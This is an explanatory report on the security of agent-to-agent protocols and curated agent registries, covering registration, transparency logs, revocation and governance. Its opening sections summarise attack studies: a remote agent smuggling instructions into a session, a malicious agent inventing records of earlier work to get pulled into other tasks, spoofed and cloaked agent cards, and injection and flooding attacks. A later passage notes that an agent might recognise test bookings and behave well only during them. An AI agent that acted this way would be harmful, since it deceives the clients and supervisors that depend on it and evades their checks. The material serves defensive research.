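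Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack relies on a client that trusts its peer, and it could affect any protocol in which agents remember earlier messages. Unit 42 had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

The failure occurs when the client treats every follow-up message as part of the job. Unit 42 recommends comparing each message with the user's original request and ending the session if the subject drifts. For sensitive actions such as a share purchase, it recommends asking a person for approval through a channel the model cannot influence, so that a deceived model cannot reword the question.

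An unvetted peer's influence can also carry over into later tasks. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supervisor agent with nine specialist agents, one of which tried to get itself included in tasks outside its role. For example, a payment agent might try to take part when the user only wanted to send a message. All the agents used the same model, and the attacker had one attempt. When it relied only on its own messages, the supervisor wrongly involved it in 28 to 85 per cent of later tasks, depending on the model.

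Fabricated evidence made some supervisors much easier to persuade. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted a bare claim of new responsibilities in 16 per cent of cases, but in 99 per cent when the attacker invented a record of having handled such tasks before. In a run of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the attacker made its ninth and last attempt at task 63. The attacker's success rate kept rising afterwards, to about 67 per cent near task 80, because the supervisor had stored the false claims in its memory.

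Agents that resist at first can also be manipulated later. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents in New York, this happened to 84.6 per cent of those that first rejected a malicious suggestion.

Better instructions protected against some attacks more than others. When Zhang and colleagues told the supervisor not to accept other agents' claims of authority, the bare claim's success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83 to 26 per cent. The same instruction had little effect when the attacker pretended an earlier task was still under way, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. A stronger defence would be to have ordinary software outside the model enforce a fixed rule about which agents may take part in which tasks. The experiment did not use A2A, and its attacker was already part of the system, so it is most relevant to peers that a client has admitted and continues to use.

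### How often the attacks succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on a small system built from the A2A project's official sample code, with versions for travel, healthcare and finance. A host agent received the user's request and passed it over A2A to three remote agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

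The benchmark contains 1,800 tasks. Each domain has 100 tasks for each of five attacks and 100 benign tasks. To test a sixth attack, capability cloaking, the researchers added a malicious agent with a harmless-looking card to the system and ran the benign tasks. They also tested four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commonly used filter, placed between the user and the system.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Attacker's side | Success in travel, healthcare and finance (%) | Success with the filter (%) |
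|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Adds altered copies of a genuine card | Remote agent | 82, 82, 83 | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides malicious functions behind a harmless card | Remote agent | 100, 100, 100 | Not tested |
| Script injection | Returns a document containing code that a browser might run | Remote agent | 100, 100, 100 | 94, 93, 91 |
| Request forgery | Sends a link that makes the remote agent fetch data from its own internal network | Requester | 100, 100, 100 | 37, 23, 48 |
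| Task flooding | Starts many tasks that then wait for more information | Requester | 100, 100, 100 | 91, 85, 90 |
| Cycle overflow | Makes two agents refine each other's results endlessly | Requester | 100, 100, 100 | 66, 73, 70 |

Half of these attacks come from the agent making the request. They matter to Harbour because the travel agent may be its unvetted peer, but they don't show what a remote agent can do to its client.

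In the spoofing test, the five models on average did only a little better than chance. Each test mixed ten fake cards with one genuine card, so a random choice would have picked a fake about 91 per cent of the time. The cards had no signatures, and some fakes differed from the original only in a version number or a single setting, so the models had little evidence of which card was genuine. The result is a good reason not to let a model judge authenticity by reading, but it doesn't apply to a client that checks signatures against a pinned key.

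The 100 per cent figures also depend on how the researchers defined success. Script injection succeeded if the client received a document containing a marker string, whether or not a browser ran any code. Cloaking succeeded if the system failed to detect the malicious agent, and the sample system seems to have had nothing designed to detect one. The agent went undetected even though the researchers had told it to label its answers as fabricated and to inflate every number at least a hundredfold.

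With the cloaked agent in the system, the score on benign tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

The filter worked best against request forgery, where the internal addresses are easy to recognise. It did little against task flooding, in which each request can look like an ordinary hotel search. Li and colleagues don't report how many legitimate requests it blocked. They acknowledge that they did not build a fully hardened system and leave that to future work. Such gaps are common in this field. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of multi-agent systems, identified 44 security evaluations. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of the 42 also tested a defence.

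A2ASecBench mostly counts an attack as successful when it takes effect, but another agent might catch the problem before it does harm. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) therefore followed attacks to the end of each task in *Agent-Canary-Mas*. They built 975 pairs of tasks, each with a benign and a malicious version, and ran 325 pairs on A2A. The malicious peer had valid credentials, so it passed every identity check. In one finance example, the peer rewrites its description so that a coordinator queries it, instead of the proper service, to find out whether a batch of payments is approved. The payment agent might accept the answer or check it against the records.

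With three models from 2026, 98 to 100 per cent of the attacks on A2A took effect on average, and 83 to 86 per cent of those changed the outcome of the task. Later agents therefore stopped only a few of the attacks.

Liu and colleagues then added a guard that checks, before an agent uses a peer's message, whether the peer has the authority for that use. The payment agent could then read a peer's reply as information without accepting it as approval. On A2A finance tasks with one model, the guard reduced the share of attacks that took effect from 90.9 to 48.2 per cent, and the share of those that changed the outcome from 72.2 to 20.1 per cent. Multiplying these averages suggests that attacks changed the outcome of roughly two-thirds of the tasks without the guard and a tenth with it. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 99.4 to 96.4 per cent. The business consequences were simulated,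 and the model that ran the agents also judged many of the outcomes, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

### Organisations that connect only their own agents

A company that uses A2A only between agents it wrote, at addresses it configured, largely avoids card imitation and skill inflation. Outsiders cannot add a copied card to a list that only the company can edit, and its developers have little reason to exaggerate what their agents can do. Unit 42 also considers session smuggling less of a risk where one administrator controls all the agents.

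Many current deployments may be of this kind. Eon, for example, runs both ends of its connections. A scan of 36.1 million domains found only 310 cards, which also suggests that few organisations offer agents to strangers yet. The scan would, however, have missed agents listed only in private directories.

But A2A exists so that agents can find and use agents written by others. A company that never uses outside agents gains a common message format but has little need for discovery. Once the travel company connects to Harbour's agent, the objection no longer applies to that connection or to any internal agent that later reads Harbour's replies.

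Even a closed system can contain a compromised agent. In LevelBlue's scenario, an attacker breaks into one internal agent, perhaps through a flaw in its operating system, and rewrites its agent card to draw in tasks and data that the agent would not normally receive. An in-house agent can also pick up malicious instructions from a web page or an email without anyone breaking into it. A company that connects only its own agents can therefore skip most checks on strangers, but it still has to limit what each agent can do and require approval for serious actions.

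## How a curated registry vouches for an agent

A curated registry is a directory whose operator lists an agent only after it passes stated admission checks, and can remove it later. A travel company that relies on one doesn't have to examine every hotel's agent itself, but it still has to decide how much to trust the registry's checks. Those checks range from proof that the applicant controls a domain name to a supervised trial of the agent's work.

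Several other services overlap with a curated registry, but only the registry admits agents, and keeps or removes them, under a stated policy. A search index finds agents that claim a certain skill, without vouching for the claim. For example, the AI Catalog format that AGNTCY (2026) describes is on its own a static JSON index that can list agents, tools and other catalogues. A name service turns a name into an address, and a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to a name. A reputation score summarises past conduct, so it gives little information about a newcomer.

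Real systems often combine these jobs. *InterSAGE* compares its registry to a certificate authority because the registry issues certificates to agents, but it also enrols their developers and limits what each agent may do. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expired on 15 October 2026, divides the jobs between organisations. A registration authority checks domains and issues certificates, while other organisations build search indexes and compute trust scores. By the definition above, the registration authority is a curated registry with deliberately low entry requirements. An applicant needs only a domain, a version number, one endpoint and a certificate request.

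A2A has no standard registry. Its discovery guide describes curated registries as one way to find agents, but leaves out how agents register and how clients send queries. Ghumare points out that the client's developer has to choose a catalogue or build one. The IETF's survey of agent discovery proposes no mechanism either. Two registries can therefore call an agent "verified" after quite different checks, and a client that uses both has to read both policies.

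### From application to listing

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* describes the process in detail. Researchers at China's domain-name registry, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published it in September 2026. Its design uses a hierarchy modeled on DNS. An Agent Root keeps the list of approved registries, each Agent Registry admits agents and publishes their records, and Agent Resolvers copy those records and answer clients' queries. The researchers call their prototype ATI, for "agent trust infrastructure".

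If Harbour Hotels applied to an ATI registry, registration would go like this:

1. Harbour's software generates a key pair. It sends the registry the public key, the identifier `harbour.example`, and a description with the agent's name, version, endpoint, protocol and skills.
2. The registry asks Harbour to publish a particular value in the DNS records of `harbour.example`, and rejects the application if the value does not appear.
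3. The registry verifies the description and rewrites it in a standard form.
4. It creates a composite name by adding its own suffix to Harbour's identifier. In the researchers' example, `abc.com` registers under the suffix `atiagent.cn` and becomes `abc.com.atiagent.cn`.
5. It ties that name to the public key, the version and two certificates. One comes from a private authority and serves agents within the same organisation or platform. The other leads back to a public authority, so that outsiders can check it.
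6. It records the registration in a transparency log and publishes the agent's DNS records and cards.

The application proves nothing by itself, because Harbour wrote every field. For this reason, the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), which describes another registry network, warns against admitting an agent based only on a website account, an email address or a description.

The DNS test shows that the applicant controlled the domain on the day of the test. As with a TLS certificate, the client still has to assume the link between the domain and the hotel chain. The link is even weaker when someone else hosts the agent. *Agent Name Service*, a design document for ANS, gives the example of a supplier whose invoicing agent runs at `supplier-invoicing.platform.example.com`. The test confirms that the platform controls the domain but doesn't verify anything about the supplier. To establish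 that link, a registry has to check the organisation itself, for instance against its Legal Entity Identifier, a standard number for companies, but ANS makes this check optional.

Few registries seem to test what an agent does. ATI's registry verifies the agent's description, but the paper mentions no test of the skills listed there, and one is unlikely because registration took only 58 milliseconds on average. The "agent review" operation took 4 milliseconds and covered only the name. A client that finds Harbour's agent through ATI learns which skills Harbour declared, but has to assume that the agent has them.

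In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose testing an agent before the registry lists it. The agent's creator picks measurable claims from a library, such as the ability to buy an item. The agent then performs a dummy task in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it ran. Independent verifiers compare the record of the task with the claims and put the result on a blockchain. A client would then know that the agent had done the task once, under test conditions, but would know much less about its ability to do other tasks. The creator also chooses which claims to test. Goenka and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate the system, including its resistance to fake capability claims.

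A registry can also publish test results and let the client decide whether to trust the agent. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a registry on Amazon's cloud stores evaluation scores in each agent's listing and updates them after every round of tests. How informative the scores are depends on the tests, which the agent's operator may have designed.

Once the checks are complete, the registry publishes a signed listing that clients can verify with the registry's key. The signature works as it does on an agent card, except that the registry, rather than the agent's owner, vouches for the entry. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) adds a second check. After a registrar examines the application, a central platform verifies the applicant's proof of control, the registrar's authority and the integrity of the files, then issues its own proof of publication. One careless registrar therefore cannot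 publish an entry alone. But the registrar and the platform look at the same documents, and neither would notice that Harbour's agent always books the most expensive room. Xu treats fitness for use as separate from publication and leaves the last checks to the caller.

### Looking up an agent

An ATI client never has to contact a registry. The resolver copies the list of approved registries from the Agent Root, copies the agents' records from those registries, and builds a searchable index. When the travel agent asks for a hotel-booking agent, the resolver finds candidates and discards any that have expired, come from a distrusted registry or do not support the level of authentication the client requires. It returns the rest with their cards, certificates and log references. The travel agent verifies this evidence itself and then opens a mutual TLS connection to the agent it chooses.

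The travel agent can verify what it receives, but it can't tell whether the resolver left anything out. If the resolver's operator dropped Harbour to favour a rival chain, every certificate and signature in the answer would still be valid.

ATI lets the client choose how much to verify:

| Level | What the client checks | What it still takes on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The public and private certificates, over mutual TLS | That the registry and the authorities issued them to the right party |
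| Enhanced | Also the transparency log and the certificate's fingerprint | That the log entry is true, and that others see the same log |
| Advanced | Also a signed DNS record that names the certificate's key | That whoever controls the DNS zone is honest |

The advanced level uses DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, and DANE, which publishes a certificate's key or fingerprint in DNS. It helps against a certificate authority that issues a certificate to the wrong party. It seems to protect less against a dishonest registry. The composite name `harbour.example.atiagent.cn` would lie in the registry's own part of DNS, so the registry could change the certificate and the DNS record together. ANS avoids this by leaving each agent on its owner's domain and not letting the registration authority write the records that hold certificate fingerprints.

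ANS also has levels, called Bronze, Silver and Gold. They describe which checks a client carried out rather than grading the agent, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

The ATI prototype answered lookups in 25 milliseconds on average, and 99 per cent of them within 165 milliseconds, not counting the client's checks. It handled more than 29,000 lookups and 19,000 registrations a second, with each component on one server. The researchers also registered and looked up agents on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform. These tests show that such a registry can be fast, but the researchers report no tests of attacks on the system and no measurement of how quickly a revocation takes effect. They add that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe output.

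### How a transparency log exposes a false entry

A registry that controls its own records could show the travel company a false key for Harbour and show Harbour the correct one. A transparency log makes this much harder to hide.

The log combines fingerprints, or hashes, of all its entries into a single root hash, which changes if any entry changes. The operator signs the root hash and the number of entries to produce a checkpoint. A client can ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the log at a given checkpoint contains a particular entry. According to Courtney and colleagues, an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. A consistency proof shows that the operator only added entries between two checkpoints.

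Neither proof stops the operator from keeping two logs. Suppose both contain the same first 5,000 entries, but entry 5,001 gives a false key for Harbour in the log the travel company sees and belongs to an unrelated agent in the log Harbour sees. Each company receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, because each log is sound on its own. But the two checkpoints for 5,001 entries have different root hashes, and the operator has signed both, so anyone who has both can prove the deception. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this equivocation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for such logs.

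Someone therefore has to compare checkpoints. Early designs expected users to exchange them through a "gossip" protocol, but *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) judged the few existing protocols unsuited to near-term deployment. Another method uses witnesses, independent parties that follow the log and countersign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with those they signed before. The client rejects any checkpoint that lacks enough countersignatures.

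The number of signatures a client should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If every client uses the same n witnesses and requires q signatures, any two conflicting checkpoints must share at least 2q − n signers. An honest witness would never sign both, so all the shared signers must be dishonest. With five witnesses, an attacker needs one dishonest witness if clients require three signatures, and three if they require four.

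ATI logs registrations and changes, but the paper names no witness, so a client at the enhanced level cannot tell whether Harbour sees the same log. ANS would publish its root hashes on a separate public ledger so that clients could check this.

A log can look the same to everyone and still contain false entries. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, distinguishes checking that the operator runs the log correctly from checking that its entries are true, and explains that the second check needs someone who can recognise a false entry. For a registration in Harbour's name, that is probably Harbour. Harbour has to download every entry, because a log cannot prove that a search returned all the matches.

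Registries also have legitimate reasons to return different cards for the same agent. A2A's guide allows a registry to show the public a short card and a logged-in partner a fuller one, so a client that receives an unusual card cannot assume fraud. If the registry logged a fingerprint of each version, Harbour could at least confirm that it had approved them all.

### Updates, suspension and revocation

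Under ANS, every change to an agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate. The client can then tell that Harbour has declared a new version, but not whether anyone has reviewed it. The old version remains active until Harbour revokes it, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so, so a version with a known flaw can stay valid. Under the stricter approach in the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, a current version should replace the older ones.

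ANS separates suspension from revocation. Monitoring services compare an agent's live DNS records and card with the log's record of them. A monitor cannot remove an agent, and the registration authority may not act on a single monitor's report, because that would let a malicious monitor shut down a competitor. If enough monitors report a mismatch and the authority confirms it, the authority publishes a suppression event and discovery services drop the agent from their results. The authority can later reverse this suspension, but revocation is permanent and invalidates the agent's certificates.

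Suspension mainly affects clients that are searching the registry. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* describes the registry's exclusion of draft and deprecated agents from search results as enforcement. But a travel agent that saved Harbour's address last month does not need to search again, so it will keep sending bookings unless it checks the listing before each one or an intermediary blocks the traffic.

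An active entry also shows only that the registry's operators have not acted against it. They may have found no problem, or they may not have checked.

### How long a revoked agent stays accepted

Suppose clients download the registry's list every 24 hours, at times spread evenly over the day, and the registry revokes Harbour's agent at noon. A client that refreshes just after noon learns of the revocation almost immediately, while one that refreshed just before noon keeps accepting the agent for almost 24 more hours. The average delay is 12 hours. For a refresh interval T, the average delay is T/2 and the longest is T.

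After t hours, the share of clients that still accept the agent is 1 − t/24, so three-quarters of them accept it at six in the evening. If Harbour's agent normally takes 200 bookings an hour, it will take about 200 × 12 = 2,400 more after being revoked.

Each extra layer of copies adds to the delay. If a resolver refreshes its records from the registry once a day and clients refresh from the resolver once a day, the average delay rises to 24 hours and the maximum to 48. ATI has this layered structure, but its designers do not give a refresh interval.

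Clients can refresh more often, but they then send the registry more requests. The table assumes a million clients, each sending one request per refresh. If clients check on every task, it assumes each carries out 1,000 tasks a day.

| When clients check | Average delay | Longest delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 278 |
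| Every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,333 |
| Before every task | Close to zero | Close to zero | 11,574 |

ATI's prototype handled more than twice the last figure, so constant checking may be feasible at average load, although traffic could be several times higher at busy times.

Privacy is a harder problem, because if the travel agent asks about Harbour before every booking, its queries reveal to the registry how much business the two companies do and when. Courtney and colleagues don't make the registration authority responsible for query privacy. They recommend that discovery services use anonymous relays or methods that hide what a client is looking up. Downloading the whole list also hides the client's interest, but brings back the refresh delay.

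Alternatively, Harbour's agent could collect a signed statement of its status from the registry every hour and present it to clients. The registry would then learn only that Harbour was operating. The statement has to carry a recent date. ANS lets an agent attach a log receipt to its card, and a client can verify the receipt without contacting the log. However, the receipt shows only that the registry recorded the agent, not that the agent is still in good standing.

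A client also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the registry. Under ANS, a client that cannot reach the log falls back to certificates and DNS and records that it did so. An attacker who can block the connection can therefore force the weaker check. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a system that instead refuses to proceed when it cannot reach the revocation service. This is safer, but an outage at the service could stop legitimate business everywhere. A client could refuse only payments during an outage and still allow price enquiries.

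All these delays start only when the registry acts. ANS aims to detect a changed DNS record within 24 hours and to show a revocation in the certificate status records within five minutes. Even if ANS met both targets and clients refreshed daily, an attacker who altered Harbour's record could have about two days, plus the time the authority needed to confirm the reports.

### An agent that changes after approval

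Suppose Harbour passes a thorough review and then replaces its agent's model, or adds a line to its prompt that favours expensive rooms, leaving its card and keys as they were. ANS requires a new registration for such a change, but *Agent Name Service* acknowledges that the version number is a label the operator supplies, with no cryptographic link to the running code. The monitors would not detect the change either, because they compare DNS records and published documents. If Harbour rents its model from a supplier that updates it, Harbour might not know about the change.

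An honest operator can create a similar gap. With ANS's developer tools, an operator can re-register an agent with a single command and nobody has to review the update, so frequent updates are practical. An audit, however, can stay attached to the card for a year. In the draft's example, an agent registers version 1.5.0 on 5 March 2026 with a security audit dated 15 January, seven weeks earlier.

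The registry can test agents again without warning. If Harbour's changed agent overcharges on 1 per cent of bookings, the chance that n test bookings include at least one overcharge is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 bookings and 95 per cent for 300. This holds only if the agent treats test bookings like any others. If it can recognise the registry's tests, for instance because they all come from the same address, even thousands of them may reveal nothing.

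Hardware could eventually prove which software is running, and Courtney and colleagues list this as future work. Such a proof would reveal a replaced model or prompt if it covered them, but someone would still have to judge whether the new version was acceptable. Until then, a registry can make approvals expire sooner, require operators to report changes, and remove operators who don't.

### A listed agent that delegates to an unlisted one

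A listing covers only the agent that applied. If Harbour's agent passes the traveller's card details to a payment agent that no registry has examined, every check on Harbour still succeeds. The travel agent sees only Harbour's replies, because A2A treats each agent as opaque.

A registry could require its members to delegate only to other members, or to declare their subcontractors. It would have trouble enforcing either rule because it does not see the traffic between agents. Kroehl's system instead puts limits in the agent's authorisation, which can forbid delegation altogether and set a minimum trust score for counterparties. A bank that checks the authorisation could refuse a payment request from an agent that Harbour had no right to involve. This doesn't help if Harbour's agent sends the card details as text, because the unlisted agent can read them without authorisation.

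Revocation has the same limit. In *InterSAGE*, revoking an agent's certificate also invalidates the certificates of all agents that received their authority from it. This reaches every agent in the recorded chain of delegation, but an unlisted contractor outside the chain has no certificate to revoke. The travel company's best protection is to give Harbour only what the booking needs and to have a contract that makes Harbour answerable for its subcontractors.

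### A compromised registry

An attacker who takes over a registry can list a malicious agent, replace Harbour's key, delay a revocation or remove an honest competitor. The damage reaches every client that trusts the registry, without any attack on the clients themselves. A client that has already stored Harbour's key would reject a replacement, so false entries are most dangerous to clients dealing with Harbour for the first time.

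Logging limits how long the attacker can stay hidden. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." In ANS, each log entry names the server that processed the registration, so auditors who discover a break-in can find everything that server approved. The log's operator also checks the server's signature before adding an entry, but an attacker who controls the server can produce valid signatures.

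This works best if different organisations run the registry and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that one company may run both, and that the protection fails if the two operators collude. Publishing the root hashes on an outside ledger would stop them from changing past entries, but they could still publish a false entry there from the start.

ATI lets the Agent Root revoke a whole registry, after which resolvers should stop returning its agents. This removes the false entries along with every legitimate agent in the registry. If an attacker had added three of a registry's 10,000 agents, the 9,997 legitimate ones would also disappear from search results until their operators registered them elsewhere.

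## Who should run the registry

The harm a bad registry can do depends on who else can correct it. Registries differ in who can admit an agent, who can remove one, and whose record a client accepts when two registries disagree.

A single operator decides all of this. It may be a public body that lists agents for everyone, or a company that keeps a catalogue for its own staff. If the travel company's catalogue drops Harbour's agent, the travel agent stops using it, even if public registries still list it. The strongest argument for a single operator is clear responsibility. Harbour knows where to apply and appeal, the client needs only one trust anchor, and the operator can remove an agent without anyone else's agreement.

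In a federation, several registries each admit and remove their own agents, and they recognise one another's listings under common rules. A central body or an agreement among members settles which registries belong. A hotel association could vet booking agents and a group of banks could vet payment agents, so each would judge the kind of agent it knows best. The members also need a rule for disputes over whether to revoke an agent's listing. If clients follow the registry that issued Harbour's name, a careless issuer can keep a bad agent in circulation. If they treat any member's revocation as final, one member can shut out a competitor's hotels.

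In an open listing, anyone can add an agent without permission, and nobody can remove it. Clients judge agents for themselves using published evidence such as signatures, test results and customer ratings. They also have to decide for themselves when two listings disagree, so they need reliable evidence.

### Eight designs compared

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares the MCP registry, A2A's agent cards, Microsoft Entra Agent ID, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA index. Several of the researchers work at MIT, where NANDA began, or at Cisco, which started AGNTCY, so they were partly judging their own institutions' designs. The survey is also becoming outdated. It gives `mcp.json` as the MCP registry's description file and `/.well-known/agent.json` as the address of an A2A card, and both names have since changed.

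The official MCP registry has a single operator and lists tool servers, not A2A agents. It launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, from April 2026, sets no date for general release. To list a server, a publisher must prove control of a GitHub account, a domain or a website. Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". A removed server usually stays visible through the registry's interface with the status "deleted", so other directories that copied the entry have to act on that status themselves.

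Company catalogues can be much stricter. Singh and colleagues describe Entra Agent ID as a managed directory that companies use to control their agents' life cycles and access. A curator approves or rejects each entry in Amazon's catalogue, and administrators can remove entries later, according to *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, HKU SPACE's repost of an Amazon article. An administrator chooses which projects Google's registry covers, as Google Cloud's *Key concepts* explains, so one team can govern the agents of many departments. The registry can also lock agents to one version of a tool and restrict where they send traffic, according to Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*.

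OpenAgenet divides the work among more organisations. Both a registrar and a central platform called the Root must approve each listing. Under the *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, a committee governs each "trust domain" and decides who may run its registrars and search services. Several domains could later recognise one another without a global authority, but in November 2026 Xu still considered coordination between Roots unfinished.

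NANDA is at an earlier stage. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) describes a "quilt" of registries run by companies, institutions and blockchain communities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) described the project as still assembling this federation, in which many operators would publish signals about each agent's accuracy, timeliness and incidents.

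AGNTCY's directory spreads its records over many servers with no central authority. It identifies each record by a hash of its content, so a client can detect a server that returns an altered record (AGNTCY, 2026). But the client cannot tell from the hash which of two genuine records is current, because Harbour's old description still matches its own hash after Harbour publishes a new one. The Linux Foundation has hosted the project since 2025, but it helps govern the software, not the listings.

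Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a common format and search interface for registries, written in part by people at Google and Hugging Face. Harbour would publish a catalogue file on its own website, and any search service could index it without asking. ARD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says trust lies in "the curation of the registry, not … the protocol". The relevance score in a search result must not be used as a safety rating. The FAQ also argues that a bad actor cannot get into a registry that did not choose to index it. That is true of a hand-picked registry, but a service that automatically crawls the web does not really choose each agent it indexes.

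The ERC-8004 registries are the most open of the eight. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. It defines one registry for identities, one for customer feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register.

| Design | Who admits an agent | Who can remove it | Whose record counts in a dispute | State |
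|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | The registry, after proof of an account, domain or website | The maintainers | Each downstream registry sets its own policy | Running as a preview |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company that uses it | The same company | The company's directory | Microsoft service, as described in 2025 |
| AGNTCY directory | Any server that accepts the record | Each server, for its own copy | The client checks the hash and the domain | Version 1 since February 2026 |
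| NANDA index | Each member registry | Each member registry | The client weighs credentials and trust scores | Under construction in August 2026 |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority, after a domain test | The same authority | The client checks the owner's DNS records and the log | Draft expired in October 2026 |
| ARD | Each search service | Each service, from its own index | The client chooses which services to use | Proposal, version 0.91, August 2026 |
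| OpenAgenet | A registrar, then the Root | The Root | The Root, within its own domain | Reference implementation |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | No operator | The client | Live since January 2026 |

The two federations that rely on several independent operators have little practical record. ARD has more. The first count, in API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), covered 37,751 reachable domains in July, nine weeks after the first draft, and found only nine publishers, none of which conformed fully to the specification. Four registries were running, and any referrals they made were to other indexes run by the same operator. Only two of the eleven organisations that contributed to ARD had published a catalogue on any of the domains checked. A separate search of the contributors' main domains, in dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*, found only Hugging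 Face's catalogue. Federation under ARD was possible in July but had not really started.

### The argument for curation

The argument for having someone vet agents rests on four premises:

1. Clients cannot judge unfamiliar peers well enough themselves.
2. A curator can.
3. The curator has good reasons to judge honestly.
4. The judgement is still correct when a client relies on it.

Clients can check keys and domains without help, but those checks don't show whether Harbour's agent books the right room at a fair price. The travel company could find out by making test bookings, which is reasonable for one important partner but impractical for hundreds of hotels. If a proper review costs €2,000 and 500 companies each carry one out, they spend €1 million in total, whereas one shared review costs them €4 each. So the main argument for a curator is cost, and it is weakest for a large company with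 only a few partners.

It is less clear that curators can judge agents well. The MCP registry checks who owns a name but leaves scanning server code to others, according to Model Context Protocol. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) ran a pattern-based scanner over the source code of 14,353 servers from the registry, and it reported serious weaknesses in 11.14 per cent of them. After measuring the scanner's accuracy on 414 hand-labelled findings, he lowered the estimate to about 7.6 per cent. A registry that removed every server the scanner flagged would therefore have removed roughly 500 by mistake. The most common problem was a server open to the network without a login, which is fairly easy to confirm. A2A agents are harder to review because their operators keep the code hidden, so a curator has to test them from outside.

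The curator's incentives depend on who pays it and who is harmed by a bad listing. A registry that charges applicants loses income whenever it rejects one, while its clients suffer most of the harm from a dishonest agent. A cloud company that runs a registry may also have to judge agents that compete with the ones it sells. Agent Community's *ARD Finds the Agent, AID Proves It* (2026) argues that no party should own a trust anchor that certifies its own agents. The article promotes Agent Community's own vendor-neutral standard, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

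Even a non-profit registry can give vetting a low priority. The success criteria in the MCP registry's charter include 99.9 per cent uptime and listing most of the popular servers. None measures how many malicious entries the maintainers catch, or how quickly.

The risk of losing clients discourages commercial registries from listing agents that cause obvious failures, such as stolen card details. It is less effective against an agent that always picks the most expensive room within the limit, because travellers may never notice, and those who do are unlikely to blame the registry. Charging the same fee whether or not an agent passes would help, as would making the registry pay part of a client's losses. A company catalogue has the best incentives because the company that approves the agent also pays for its mistakes.

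The remaining premise, that a judgement stays current, has the least support in the evidence. Kraishan examined the full MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertised, and 40.6 per cent had done so silently. More important for security, 4.2 per cent had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping the same registry identity, and MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server. Many of these changes are probably routine maintenance, and the study did not count attacks. But without notification, a client cannot tell whether a move is harmless or a hijack.

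Listings also go stale because services disappear. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) tried to connect to 179 listed MCP endpoints, and only 76 (42.5 per cent) accepted a connection within five seconds. However, 150 of the endpoints came from Smithery, a commercial directory, so the result mostly reflects that directory and not the official registry.

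Kraishan recommends that clients protect themselves by pinning what the curator approved. The client records the agent's endpoint, version and description at the time of approval. If any of them changes, it stops using the agent until someone has reviewed it again. Approvals of A2A agents still need an expiry date, because pinning misses changes that don't affect these fields.

The premises support using a company catalogue for sensitive work much better than relying on a public registry's approval. The public registry is still useful for finding candidates. The MCP registry's policy encourages this division by leaving most moderation to downstream registries, and ARD lets an organisation merge its own vetted entries with outside results. The travel company could find fifty hotel agents through a public search, review the five it needs, and let its travel agent use only those.

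### Gatekeepers and single points of failure

Whoever admits agents to a registry can also keep competitors out. Balija and colleagues warn that central directories could bring back "the very gatekeeping that the internet dismantled", and ARD similarly criticises "unilateral gatekeepers". Strict checks can favour incumbents even when the operator is fair, since an international hotel chain can more easily afford a security audit than a family-run hotel.

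Removing the gate does not remove this advantage. ARD suggests that search services could use publisher identity, compliance records and past usage to choose results. A new hotel agent has no past usage, so it may never appear near the top, even if it enters the index on its first day. Ownership can also become concentrated in an open registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1 per cent of digital wallets on Ethereum held 58.5 per cent of the agents registered there under ERC-8004. Some of those wallets belong to platforms that register agents for others, so more people run these agents than the figure suggests.

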